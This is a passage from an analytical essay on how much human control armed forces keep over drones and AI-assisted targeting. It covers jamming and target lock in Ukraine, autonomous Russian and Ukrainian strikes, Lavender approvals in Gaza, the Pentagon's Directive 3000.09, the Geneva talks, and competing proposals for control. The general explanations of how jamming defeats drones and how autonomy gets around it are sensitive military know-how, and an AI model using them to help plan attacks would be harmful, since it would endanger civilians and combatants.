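The surveys record which form of control people say they would prefer, and the experiments record what people do with the form they are given. Neither puts anyone in danger, and no participant had to listen to troops on the radio asking where their air support was. Participants in the drone experiment could lose at most a $50 prize for the best score, and officers answering Lushenko's questionnaire lost nothing by choosing the slower option.

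The officers' wish for some human control fits much of the combat record. By 2008, controllers in Iraq and Afghanistan had gone back to clearing attacks one at a time. The controllers who used Reapers so heavily in Syria were still dealing with human crews, so their use of drones shows that controllers would accept remote pilots but is not evidence that they would accept having no pilot. The officers' lower rating for manual operation also fits complaints such as Brady's that controllers sometimes keep too much control.

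The actions of Patriot crews in 2003 are harder to reconcile with officers' preference for shared control, since the crews ran their system largely automatically. But they were expecting missiles that would leave them almost no time, and Lushenko's descriptions did not include how long anyone had to decide. An officer might sincerely prefer shared control when reading about a weapon in a classroom, and still select automatic mode when a salvo is incoming. That would be inconsistent only if the officer meant the preference to apply no matter how little time there was.

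People can also sincerely want human oversight without getting much of it. The students who chose a Tomahawk had complete authority over the decision, yet some still seem to have followed the computer's wrong advice. People asked whether they want a human to approve attacks presumably imagine one who notices mistakes.

The drone and Tomahawk experiments can't show why people avoid closer control, because the researchers assigned the form of control. A better test would let operators switch between consent and exception during a session, and would deduct money for every minute that simulated troops waited under fire and for every wrong release. Losing money doesn't reproduce the danger of being under fire, but the researchers could vary the deduction for waiting step by step and see when people switched. Operators who stayed with exception when the deduction was very small, or with consent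 when it was very large, would be basing their choice on something other than the expected losses.

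## Drones and machine-assisted targeting in Ukraine and Gaza

Drone crews in Ukraine sometimes give up closer control over a weapon because no signal can reach it, or because keeping control would take money, range or time that the unit would rather use for something else. Israeli intelligence officers have described cases in Gaza in which closer control was only nominal, because an officer approved every attack but checked almost nothing.

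Much of the evidence comes from armies at war, companies that sell drones, and anonymous witnesses, so the credibility of a claim depends heavily on its source.

### How jamming cuts the pilot's link

The usual strike drone in Ukraine is a small first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers into the target while watching video from its camera. The pilot's commands and the drone's video travel by radio. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, and if the noise is strong enough, the drone stops receiving commands or the pilot loses the video.

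Jamming gets worse as the drone approaches its target. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so a drone 100 metres from a jammer and 10 kilometres from its pilot's equally powerful transmitter receives the jammer's signal 10,000 times more strongly. Troops on both sides now have jammers on ordinary vehicles and in trenches, so the radio link often fails in the last part of the flight. Hills and trees can also break the link when they come between the pilot and a descending drone.

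In July 2024, an unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters that most FPV units hit their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time and new pilots as little as 10 percent, mainly because of jamming, according to The Christian Science Monitor. At those rates, most units use two or three drones per hit, and a new pilot may need ten.

### Locking on before the link fails

With terminal guidance, software finishes an attack that a pilot has begun. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes one such strike near Borysivka, a border village under Russian control. Reconnaissance drone footage had shown signs of a Russian drone crew moving into abandoned warehouses. Two pilots tried to hit the site with ordinary drones but lost them to jamming. A third pilot then flew a Bumblebee, a quadcopter that can track a target by itself. The navigator compared the camera picture with a digital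 map and confirmed the target. The pilot said "locked" and flipped a switch that gave the software control. The Bumblebee dived, lost contact with the crew as it neared the ground, kept tracking the warehouse and exploded against its outer wall. It is unclear whether the strike hurt anyone.

By the time the link failed, the crew had chosen the building, checked its location and decided to attack it. They had not seen who was inside and were relying on the earlier drone for that. The only decision they gave up at the switch was whether to call off the attack at the last moment.

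Being able to call off an attack matters less than it may seem over such a short distance. Breaking Defense (2025) put the autonomous part of the flight at the last 100 to 1,000 metres, which takes 4 to 40 seconds at an assumed speed of 25 metres per second. An unguided bomb can fall for about as long, and nobody can call it back either. Under the US definitions, such a drone is semi-autonomous, like a homing missile.

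Unlike a bomb, a drone that tracks its target follows an object instead of falling on a place. If a lorry drives into a crowded market after the link has failed, the drone may follow it there. The software may also lose the lorry. Bohdan, a drone pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade, told Euromaidan Press that the AI targeting his unit tested was "still raw" and worked poorly with vehicles on rough ground. His comment is undated, and the software may have improved since.

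Other users are happier with AI guidance. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot called Mex said his unit could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without it. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now studies lessons from the fighting for Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment, called target lock very useful, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. He also pointed out that links can fail without enemy action. The Hornet, a mid-range strike drone, communicates with its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal, and a steep dive can turn the antenna away from the satellite.

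These are participants' accounts of particular drones, so they provide little evidence of how often the method works. The best-known estimate comes from Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Washington think tank CSIS, who wrote in 2025 that autonomous guidance could raise the hit rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. No launch counts supporting those figures have come to light. Crews may also reserve drones with autonomous guidance for valuable targets, or use them where jamming is worst, and either practice would distort a comparison with manually guided drones. But even a much smaller improvement would give a unit short of drones a strong reason to use the software.

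### Keeping the link with a cable

A fibre-optic drone avoids jamming while keeping the pilot in control. It unrolls a glass cable, thinner than fishing line, that carries the commands and video, so there is no radio link to jam. According to the Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, Russia first used them on a large scale in August 2024 against Ukrainian forces in its Kursk region, where they made the only main supply route very dangerous. Ukraine then copied them and has approved more than 80 designs of its own. These drones can reach over 30 kilometres, and one Ukrainian unit has a model that reaches about 40.

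| Type of drone | Who picks the object to hit | Can a person call it off near the target? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-controlled | The pilot | Only if the radio link lasts | Jamming |
| Radio-controlled with target lock | The pilot | Only if the radio link lasts | Software may lose or mistake the target |
| Fibre-optic | The pilot | Yes, unless the cable breaks | Price, speed and range |
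| Self-targeting, with no radio | Software, near a place that people chose | No | Software may choose badly, and nobody can correct it |

Good fibre-optic cable has risen from about $4 to nearly $30 a kilometre, according to UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement*, which summarizes a Financial Times article. Oleksandr Yakovenko, who founded the Ukrainian drone maker TAF Industries, said that the cable for a 30-kilometre drone can cost nearly $1,000. He has reason to complain about his suppliers, but his figure agrees with the price per kilometre. Some manufacturers now prefer wireless systems, including Starlink terminals at about $300.

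Suppose a bare drone costs $500 and a target-lock module $100 (both prices are invented). A brigade with $90,000 can then buy 60 drones with a $1,000 cable each, or 150 with target lock. With the cable, a pilot can abort if a child appears beside the target. But 150 drones may stop an assault that would otherwise overrun the brigade's trenches. A commander could therefore be justified in giving up closer control even when it is available.

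Fibre-optic drones have drawbacks besides their price. An officer of Ukraine's Azov brigade, call sign Rishala, said in 24 Канал's *Не на оптоволокні* that they are slower, climb less easily and have a shorter range than radio drones, and that the cable can snap. They are useful for ambushes and where terrain blocks radio.

Neither side publishes a full count of its drones. In September 2026, Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that fibre-optic models made up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth. Other services may have less cable, so their share could be lower. Rishala thought that the Russians opposite his battalion still used radio drones more often. He may be undercounting fibre-optic drones, because they emit no radio signal and his side mostly finds out about one after destroying it or coming across its cable. Analysts at the Chinese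 bank Huatai Securities expect drone makers to need up to 146 million kilometres of fibre in 2026. That would be 22 kilometres for each of the 6.5 million FPV drones that Russia and Ukraine together plan to build, which seems too much if radio drones are still common.

The figures for terminal guidance are older or vaguer. Of the nearly 2 million drones that Ukraine ordered in 2024, Bondar found only 10,000, or about 0.5 percent, that definitely used AI guidance. The newsletter Trench Art says that such guidance spread widely to FPV drones in 2025 and to mid-range drones in 2026. The Bumblebee's maker counted more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025. However, VTC News reported that drones under full human control were still very numerous and caused most of the casualties.

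If the National Guard's figure is right, its pilots can keep control until impact in most of their drone attacks. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) calls human approval of every attack "effectively dead", but makes an exception for fibre-optic drones, which the National Guard seems to use in most of its drone attacks.

### Drones that pick their own targets

Target lock begins after a person has marked an object. A drone that searches for a target after reaching an area has more autonomy, even if both kinds use the same camera and similar software. Official descriptions can leave it unclear which kind they mean. Ukraine's defence ministry, as reported by Euromaidan Press (2026), says that some of its long-range drones switch to autonomous control for the final approach and examine live video to identify military equipment. If nobody has marked a particular vehicle by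 then, the software chooses which one to attack.

Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, Operation Spiderweb, also went beyond simple target lock. Ukraine said that when some drones lost their signal, they used AI to continue along a planned route, and their warheads armed automatically when they detected their targets. People had chosen the bases, the route and the kind of target, which is closer to setting a kill box than to approving each attack, although few other objects on an air base could be mistaken for a bomber.

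In the best-documented case of a drone choosing its own target, a small Russian fixed-wing drone called a Molniya killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, experts think that operators programmed the drone to fly to the station and that, near the end of the flight, its software was to pick the exact target, such as a propane tank, from the kinds of object it had been trained to recognize.

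As evidence, Ukrainian officials and forensic investigators say that the drone had a camera but no antenna, and that none of the six or so drones in its group was transmitting. They also say it carried a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the chip company Nvidia. The computer was unencrypted, so the investigators could read the terrain images in its memory and the code that listed its target types. Reporters photographed the same kind of computer in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that it was a Jetson Orin.

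The missing antenna and the Nvidia chip are weaker evidence than they look. Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a fuller Romanian account of the investigation, concedes that a drone without an antenna might be following a programmed route, but adds that such a drone wouldn't need an Nvidia chip. It might need one, though, if it navigates by comparing the ground with stored images, which also takes computing power. The list of target types is much stronger evidence. The investigators who read it are Ukrainian, and Ukraine is a party to the war, but they described it in specific terms and the recovered hardware fits their account.

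According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The software's choice of target therefore doesn't seem to have caused the three deaths. A pilot with live video might have flown over the building. But people had already decided to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city, and a pilot carrying out that order could have killed more civilians by reaching the propane.

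Closer human control was probably possible, though perhaps not with this type of drone. Zaporizhzhia is 14 kilometres from the front line, within range of the longer-range fibre-optic drones. The Russians seem to have been testing a weapon that needs no pilot, which is useful because each side now hunts the other's pilots. Residents have propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the software, though the sheets would be unlikely to fool a human pilot for long.

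Ukraine has run its own tests. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, told The New York Times that a fully autonomous Ukrainian system had attacked fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea without killing any civilians. He was speaking on the record about a programme he had overseen, so his account is good evidence that the attacks took place. His claim about civilians is less reliable, because a drone without a communications link may send back no record of what it hit. Tom's Hardware also reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, but the source of that claim is unclear.

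Both sides have therefore carried out autonomous attacks. These still seem to be unusual, though nobody has published a reliable number. Zhluktenko says all systems now in the field "largely" keep a human in the loop, and CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukraine's AI systems typically did not find, select and attack targets by themselves. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a drone that makes an error on a 200-kilometre flight could threaten friendly troops or civilians, with nobody able to correct it.

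### Twenty seconds per name in Gaza

Israeli officers choosing targets in Gaza had no jamming problem. The dispute there is about what they did before they approved an attack.

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. The officers said they had worked with a system called Lavender in the first months of the war. Lavender rated people in Gaza by how closely they resembled known militants, and at its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. About two weeks into the war, the officers said, the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found that about 90 percent were right, and allowed officers to use the list without examining the evidence behind each name.

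One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure that the person was a man, and that he had "zero added value as a human". The armed groups' fighters are men, so a woman's name meant that Lavender had made a mistake. The check would catch an error such as a militant's old phone now belonging to a woman. But the officers said that Lavender also confused militants with policemen, civil defence workers, relatives and people with the same name, and most of those would be men too. If ten names in every hundred were wrong and nine of those ten were men, the check would catch only one of the ten mistakes.

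The Israeli military rejected this account, saying it had no AI system that identified militants or predicted whether someone was one. It said the officers had described a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that such systems were "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process". It also said its rules required an analyst to examine each target independently, and required a separate assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians before a strike.

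Part of this denial is hard to accept. At a conference in Tel Aviv in 2023, an officer from the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, introduced as Colonel Yoav, described a tool that started from known militants and searched for people like them. He said the unit had used it in the fighting of May 2021, and insisted that people made the decisions. The military had been open about another system, the Gospel, which recommends targets such as buildings. In November 2023, the military's website said the aim was for the machine's recommendation to match a person's own identification completely.

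The rest of the denial and the testimony could both be true, because the military described what its rules required and the officers described what they did. The rule that analysts must check each target independently shows that their commanders knew what a proper check was, but the analysts may not have had time to do one.

The testimony is detailed, and the officers admitted to conduct that reflected badly on them. But only six officers spoke, they chose a journalist critical of the war, and the 20-second figure is one officer's estimate of his own work. The Guardian published the same accounts, so its report is not independent confirmation. The New York Times later reported from its own interviews that the military had loosened its limits on civilian deaths after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and the military acknowledged changing its rules of engagement. This reporting supports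 what the six officers said about those limits, but it does not confirm the 20-second figure.

Working largely from published material, Human Rights Watch examined Lavender, the Gospel and two other digital tools in 2024 and warned that they relied on faulty data and could lead to unlawful attacks. No inquiry with access to the military's approval records is publicly known, so no outsider has established how long officers usually took to approve a target. Those records could probably show this, as well as how many names officers rejected. If a manual check found that one name in ten was wrong, and officers rejected far fewer than one in ten, they approved most of the wrong names.

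If the testimony is accurate, a real review was possible but slow, and the army kept the approval step while dropping most of the checking. At 20 seconds each, reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it takes about 6,200 hours, which 40 analysts working eight-hour days could finish in under three weeks. Most of the people on the list were not about to fire at anyone in the next minute, so the officers had time that a Patriot crew facing an incoming missile does not have. Ten minutes might not be enough for a doubtful case, and someone would also have to check who was in the house just before the strike.

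Automation bias would make a short review less reliable, and a second officer looking at the same screen would add little. A reviewer could identify a policeman misclassified as a fighter only by examining evidence that the system had not used or had processed incorrectly.

### American strikes in the Iran war

The United States has also used AI to help find targets in its 2026 war with Iran. ARI, drawing on press reports, says that US forces used the Maven Smart System, a Pentagon targeting system that includes Anthropic's language model Claude. Analysts told reporters that such systems allowed a faster rate of strikes than people working alone could have sustained. ARI adds that the campaign produced documented targeting errors, and that it is unclear whether human analysts had the capacity to assess the system's recommendations.

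In March 2026, a group of US senators wrote to the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, about the bombing of a school and other civilian casualties in Iran. There is no known official finding on whether AI had any part in selecting the school. An analyst using an old map could make the same mistake without AI, as could an officer who correctly identified a military building but missed the school next door. Investigators would need to know what the system recommended, what information the analyst opened before agreeing, and how many other targets were waiting at the time.

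## Whether human judgement should move from the attack to the plan

US policy requires the Pentagon to design autonomous weapons so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve every attack, although officials often speak as if it did. The wording covers both an operator who checks each target on a screen and a commander who approved an area and a time limit hours earlier and is no longer monitoring the weapon. Officers, lawyers and diplomats disagree about whether the commander's approval is enough by itself.

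### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The rule comes from the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, whose latest known version dates from January 2023. Most of it concerns how the military develops weapons. Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development starts, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. They must be satisfied that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and that its design and planned use allow for the risk to anyone who is not a target. A weapon that can't stay within the intended time and area must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. Deveraux takes this to mean that it must destroy itself or return to base, but the directive would also allow a drone to stop attacking and land in a field.

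Many weapons are exempt from this review. Those that attack only what an operator has selected don't need it, and neither do supervised systems that defend bases, ships or drones by firing at objects rather than people. The deputy secretary can also waive it in urgent cases. The directive doesn't cover mines, so the CAPTOR, a mine that attacks submarines, would need no approval under it, even though it fits the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. The directive also excludes munitions that an operator steers by hand through a wire, which would probably include fibre-optic drones.

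The Pentagon gives much less guidance on how troops should use these weapons once they have them. Anyone who authorizes or operates one must do so "with appropriate care" and obey the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. Deveraux points out that this could apply to any weapon, and that the word "appropriate" appears nearly two dozen times in the short directive. No rule specifies who may release the weapon, how large an area it may search, for how long, or how recent the information about civilians must be. Some vagueness is sensible, since a rule strict enough for a drone over a town would make Phalanx useless. But an officer can claim to have exercised appropriate judgement whether they open an area to autonomous attack for ten minutes or for a week.

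CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that on 5 June 2026 the White House ordered an update to the directive and a review every year after that. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the new version is supposed to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and that commanders at every level remain personally accountable. The 90-day deadline for the update fell on 3 September, and no new text has come to light.

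Other official documents leave the same gap. The unpublished targeting manual of April 2026 warns that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems" and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but NDTV reported that it does not supply them. A defence bill in Congress would write parts of the directive into law and make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons, but it does not say what human judgement would consist of, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

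### Geneva, November 2026

Diplomats have argued over the same question for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. A group of government experts spent three years on possible rules and adopted its report on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript of its chair's remarks to delegates.

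The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes the July draft of that report in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Under the draft, states would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. They would have to keep human judgement and control over all other autonomous weapons and test them in realistic conditions. An earlier draft, quoted by ThePrint, used the phrase "context appropriate human judgment and control". This combines "judgment", which the United States prefers, with "control", which it resists, and leaves nearly as much room for interpretation as "appropriate" alone. Some governments object even to "control". Russia argued in 2024 that "meaningful human control" had no general relation to law and only made the talks political.

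In November, the treaty's members met in Geneva to decide what to do with the report. The chair proposed two years of negotiations on a binding protocol. The United States wanted five more years of work toward a non-binding one, according to Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief*, a newsletter that summarizes press reports. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries pushed for binding rules, which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed.

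When the talks ended on 21 November, members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years, because some would not accept the word "negotiate". The experts will also recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called the agreement a significant achievement, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Until at least 2028, then, each country will set its own tiers of control within the existing law of war. That law already requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

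### The case for deciding in advance

Deveraux wants the Pentagon to stop concentrating on the last seconds of an attack and to write down what people must do before they launch the weapon. He groups these duties under certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

To be certified, operators would take a course and pass simulated missions, much as joint fires observers do now, and one army school would be in charge of training and doctrine. The commander's staff would use a checklist to set each mission's flight path, the area in which the weapon may attack, the kinds of target, and how long the weapon may operate without human contact. The Pentagon could add general prohibitions, such as on attacking people or wheeled military vehicles that look like civilian ones. If a trained staff had planned a lawful attack in this way, Deveraux would count that as appropriate human judgement,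 and nobody would have to approve the individual shots.

He also warns against reserving the decision for the secretary of war or a theatre commander, which would be easy to order but would leave the weapon unused when troops need it. He would let a division or joint task force release the most controversial weapons, such as those that search deep in enemy territory, and delegate the others to brigades or battalions. This is a good objection to one kind of excessive control, because a distant headquarters can delay attacks without knowing any more about the targets, as the Army's V Corps showed in 2003.

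Planning is weakest when a weapon searches a large area or searches for a long time, because the staff knows less about what the weapon will encounter. Deveraux's own history includes an example. In the 1990s, the US Air Force and Army developed the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, a small munition that would search an area for vehicles and attack them. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. Work, whom Deveraux quotes, attributes this to fear of unintended engagements, which grew as the search area expanded or the mission got longer.

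In an article for the Lieber Institute, Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, argues that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three things an operator needs to approve each attack: a working link, time to decide and attention to spare. An operator who approves a machine's targets in a few seconds, he writes, is "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". He would rather have a human make the decision at a stage where there is more time.

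Under his proposal, testers would certify how far each drone can be trusted with each kind of task. Commanders would divide the battlefield into cells, rate each one for risk, and set a limit on autonomy that expires at a stated time. A drone with a high enough rating could choose its own targets in an empty cell. It would need a still higher rating or direct human control over a cell with a hospital. The crew would load the map before launch so that the drone could change its behaviour at a boundary without a radio signal. When the limit expired, the drone would switch to its most restrictive mode.

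Jamming can also make a drone lose track of its position. If its error grows by one metre for every 100 metres it flies without satellite positioning, after 20 kilometres it could be 200 metres from its calculated position. It should not then be choosing targets in a cell whose edge is 150 metres from a village. Carey would refuse to certify a drone for cells that need more accuracy than it has.

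Carey makes a good argument against relying only on settings chosen before launch. A commander cannot change the settings of a drone that has lost its link, and Carey considers settings insufficient if nobody can change them when it matters. But the crew loads Carey's map before launch too, and a commander can't change it once the link is lost either. The map's advantage is that it expires, so how much it protects anyone depends on how soon it does.

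Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties in US operations, would judge control by its results. In *Redefining Human Control* (2018), written for the research organization CNA, he argues that people can prevent harm at many points in the targeting process, and that a human at the trigger is one safeguard among several. On this view, a level of control with fewer approvals is better if fewer civilians die under it. To apply this test, armed forces would have to investigate civilian deaths, work out which step had failed, and compare death rates across many attacks.

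This seems the right standard for choosing between systems, but it is a poor guide for an officer who has to decide immediately. The results come only after people have died, and a new drone, or one whose software changed recently, has no record to judge.

### The case for deciding close to the attack

In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC is concerned that the user of an autonomous weapon will probably not know who or what it will hit, or when and where. It wants human judgement and control, together with limits that reduce the room for error, but it does not demand human approval for every shot.

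The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people, partly because soldiers may be wounded or trying to surrender by the time the weapon finds them. For other targets, it would allow only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers, which would be excluded. Attacking the bus might be lawful while the soldiers are aboard but a crime an hour later, when it is carrying passengers again, even though it looks the same. Earlier drafts of the UN text included this restriction, but negotiators had removed it by July.

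Philosophers whom Deveraux cites make a related argument about human targets. Leonard Kahn holds that no algorithm can determine whether someone is a combatant, and Robert Sparrow argues that distinguishing legitimate targets depends on context, often political context. Deveraux replies that software could learn to recognize a uniform and a weapon, and will probably learn to recognize surrender too. He may be right about the technology, but the objection is strong until somebody demonstrates that software can do this. The objection is much weaker when the targets are ships and radars. Sparrow accepts that a machine could recognize surrender quite accurately in some kinds of warfare, and that the question hardly arises in others.

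Better software would not satisfy everyone. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told Al Jazeera that there is a "fundamental ethical concern" in letting an algorithm decide who lives, according to Banner and Backbone. A supporter of planning could answer that a commander who sends a weapon to kill any soldiers in an area has already made that decision. The strength of this answer depends on how much the commander knew. A commander who releases a weapon to search a valley overnight has decided something much less definite than one who has watched a tank company all morning and chosen to attack those tanks.

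The ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) set out practical controls in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020). Some apply to the weapon, such as limits on its targets, area and operating time, or a way to deactivate it. Others apply to the surroundings, such as barriers and warnings to keep civilians out. People can also supervise the weapon and intervene, which requires a communications link, a comprehensible display and an operator with no other tasks at the time. Most of these controls would fit on Deveraux's checklist. The two sides disagree mainly about whether supervision is still necessary after the planning is done.

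*Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) rejects a single level of human control for all weapons. Like Sheridan and Verplank's work, it uses a scale, which runs from a person who deliberates and chooses the target to a machine that attacks with no human involved. The strictest levels of human control would apply by default, because nobody can be sure how autonomous weapons will behave. States could make exceptions only by listing them in an international agreement.

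Few governments would oppose an exception for defence against incoming missiles. They would find it much harder to agree on one for a jammed drone attacking a supply column. The main weakness of this scheme is practical. Governments in Geneva took ten years to accept the word "elaborate", so they are unlikely to agree soon on a list of exceptions. Until they did, the default would forbid attacks by any drone that chooses its own target after losing its link, including attacks that could save the lives of the troops who launched it.

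### An empty area that fills up

In this invented case, a brigade's staff study drone video of four square kilometres of farmland behind enemy lines and correctly conclude that no civilians are there. At 2 p.m., the commander allows drones to hunt supply lorries in the area until 5 p.m. Many of these lorries are civilian models. One drone takes off at 2:55, and jamming soon cuts its link. At 3:00, two vans carrying 11 villagers enter by a farm track to collect their animals. At 3:10, the drone finds the vans, and its software labels one of them a supply lorry.

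| Scheme | Would it stop the attack? | Who would answer for the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Probably not, because the drone is within its approved area and time | Whoever authorized or operated the drone, if they took too little care |
| Deveraux | Yes, if the plan rules out wheeled vehicles or allows less than 15 minutes without contact | The commander, after an investigation of the whole mission |
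| Carey | Only if the approval loaded in the drone expires before 3:10 | Whoever rated the cell and set its expiry, or whoever certified the drone |
| Lewis | No, though repeated errors of this kind should lead to changes | Whoever was responsible for the step that failed |
| ICRC and SIPRI | Yes, if the rules exclude civilian models of lorry or troops have blocked the track | The commander, and any operator who could have intervened |
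| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Yes, because without a link nobody can approve the target | The commander, if the drone attacked without approval |

Restrictions on targets work well here because they don't depend on the link or on anyone noticing the vans. They guard against mistaken identity but do little to protect bystanders. If the drone were searching for tanks and the villagers had stopped beside one, the software would correctly identify the tank, which would be a lawful target, but the explosion could still kill all 11 people.

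A shorter approval would help in both versions, but not in every case. If civilians enter an area like this at random, about once every 12 hours on average, the chance that someone enters is about 22 percent during a three-hour approval and about 6 percent during a 45-minute one. But 45-minute approvals would not have saved these villagers, because an officer checking again at 2:45 would have found the area still empty and renewed the approval until 3:30.

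The officer also has to check the area properly each time. If staff renew the approval every 45 minutes without checking, the villagers are in as much danger as under a single three-hour approval. Suppose the brigade has 40 such areas and a proper check takes ten minutes. Renewing every approval each three hours would require three officers on duty at all times, and renewing every 45 minutes would require nine. Carey proposed his map because operators lack the attention to review every attack, but frequent renewals would use up the staff's attention instead. He expects AI to draft the maps eventually, with people deciding whether to accept them. That would save time, but a tired officer might accept a map as readily as an operator accepts a target.

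Commanders can shorten an approval until it lasts just long enough for a single attack, which is per-attack clearance. Planning ahead and deciding near the attack are therefore two ends of one range, and a commander can choose a point in between. The right point depends on how quickly the area changes. An approval to attack warships in a stretch of open sea might safely last a day, while an approval for attacks on a road that villagers use might be out of date in minutes.

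For a drone without a link, an approval that expires before the flight ends serves no purpose, because nobody can reach the drone after take-off. At 25 metres per second, a drone needs about 13 minutes to cover 20 kilometres, and longer if it has to search. A lookout who saw the vans at 3:00 could not have stopped the drone that left at 2:55. The staff could still have corrected the map for every drone launched afterwards, so watching the area is worthwhile even when jamming prevents anyone from supervising the drones.

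An approval near the attack is useful when it brings in recent information and the person giving it has time to consider it. With a fibre-optic drone, an operator would have seen the vans at 3:10 and might have called off the attack, but only because the video was newer than the plan. The extra approval would have added almost nothing if the operator had looked at the video for two seconds, or had seen only a still picture from 2 p.m. In Zabul, several people approved an attack within minutes of the release and still relied on a position that was out of date.

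Closer control carries a risk in this case too. If the vans had been enemy lorries full of shells, a rule against attacking without a link would have let them reach the guns, and the brigade might have lost soldiers that evening. A commander who knew that civilians almost never used the track, and that the guns were hitting the brigade's trenches, could reasonably accept a long approval. That approval would be much harder to justify if the guns had been quiet all day.

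### Who made the mistake

The farmland was empty when the commander approved the area at 2 p.m., so an investigator who checked only that would conclude that nobody was at fault. The investigator should ask why the commander expected the farmland to stay empty for three hours. Carey's records would help by showing who set the boundary and when the approval was due to expire, but they would not by themselves show whether that person had good reasons.

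Moving human judgement to the plan could also weaken a duty under the law of war. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, obliges attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. An operator watching the track might have noticed the villagers' vans, but if nobody was watching, the commander could say that nothing ever became apparent. It would be perverse if a force could escape the duty by arranging not to look. The separate duty to take feasible precautions partly prevents this, because an investigator can ask whether watching the track was feasible.

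Keeping a human close to the attack makes it easy to name someone as responsible, but that person may not be the one at fault. If a commander sends an operator more targets than anyone could judge and the operator approves them without careful review, the decision is recorded as the operator's, although the commander made careful judgement impossible. Deveraux would have investigators examine the whole mission, from the choice of target to the choice of weapon. He adds that an unintended attack need not end anyone's career. This may encourage officers to report mistakes, but it could also mean that nobody is held accountable for avoidable ones.

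The Pentagon could deal with part of this in its overdue revision without waiting for the talks in Geneva. It could require a commander who approves an autonomous attack to record what the approval is based on, how long it lasts and why, and who is watching for changes. In the farmland case, the commander would have had to justify the three-hour period in writing, and might have noticed that he or she had no reason for it.
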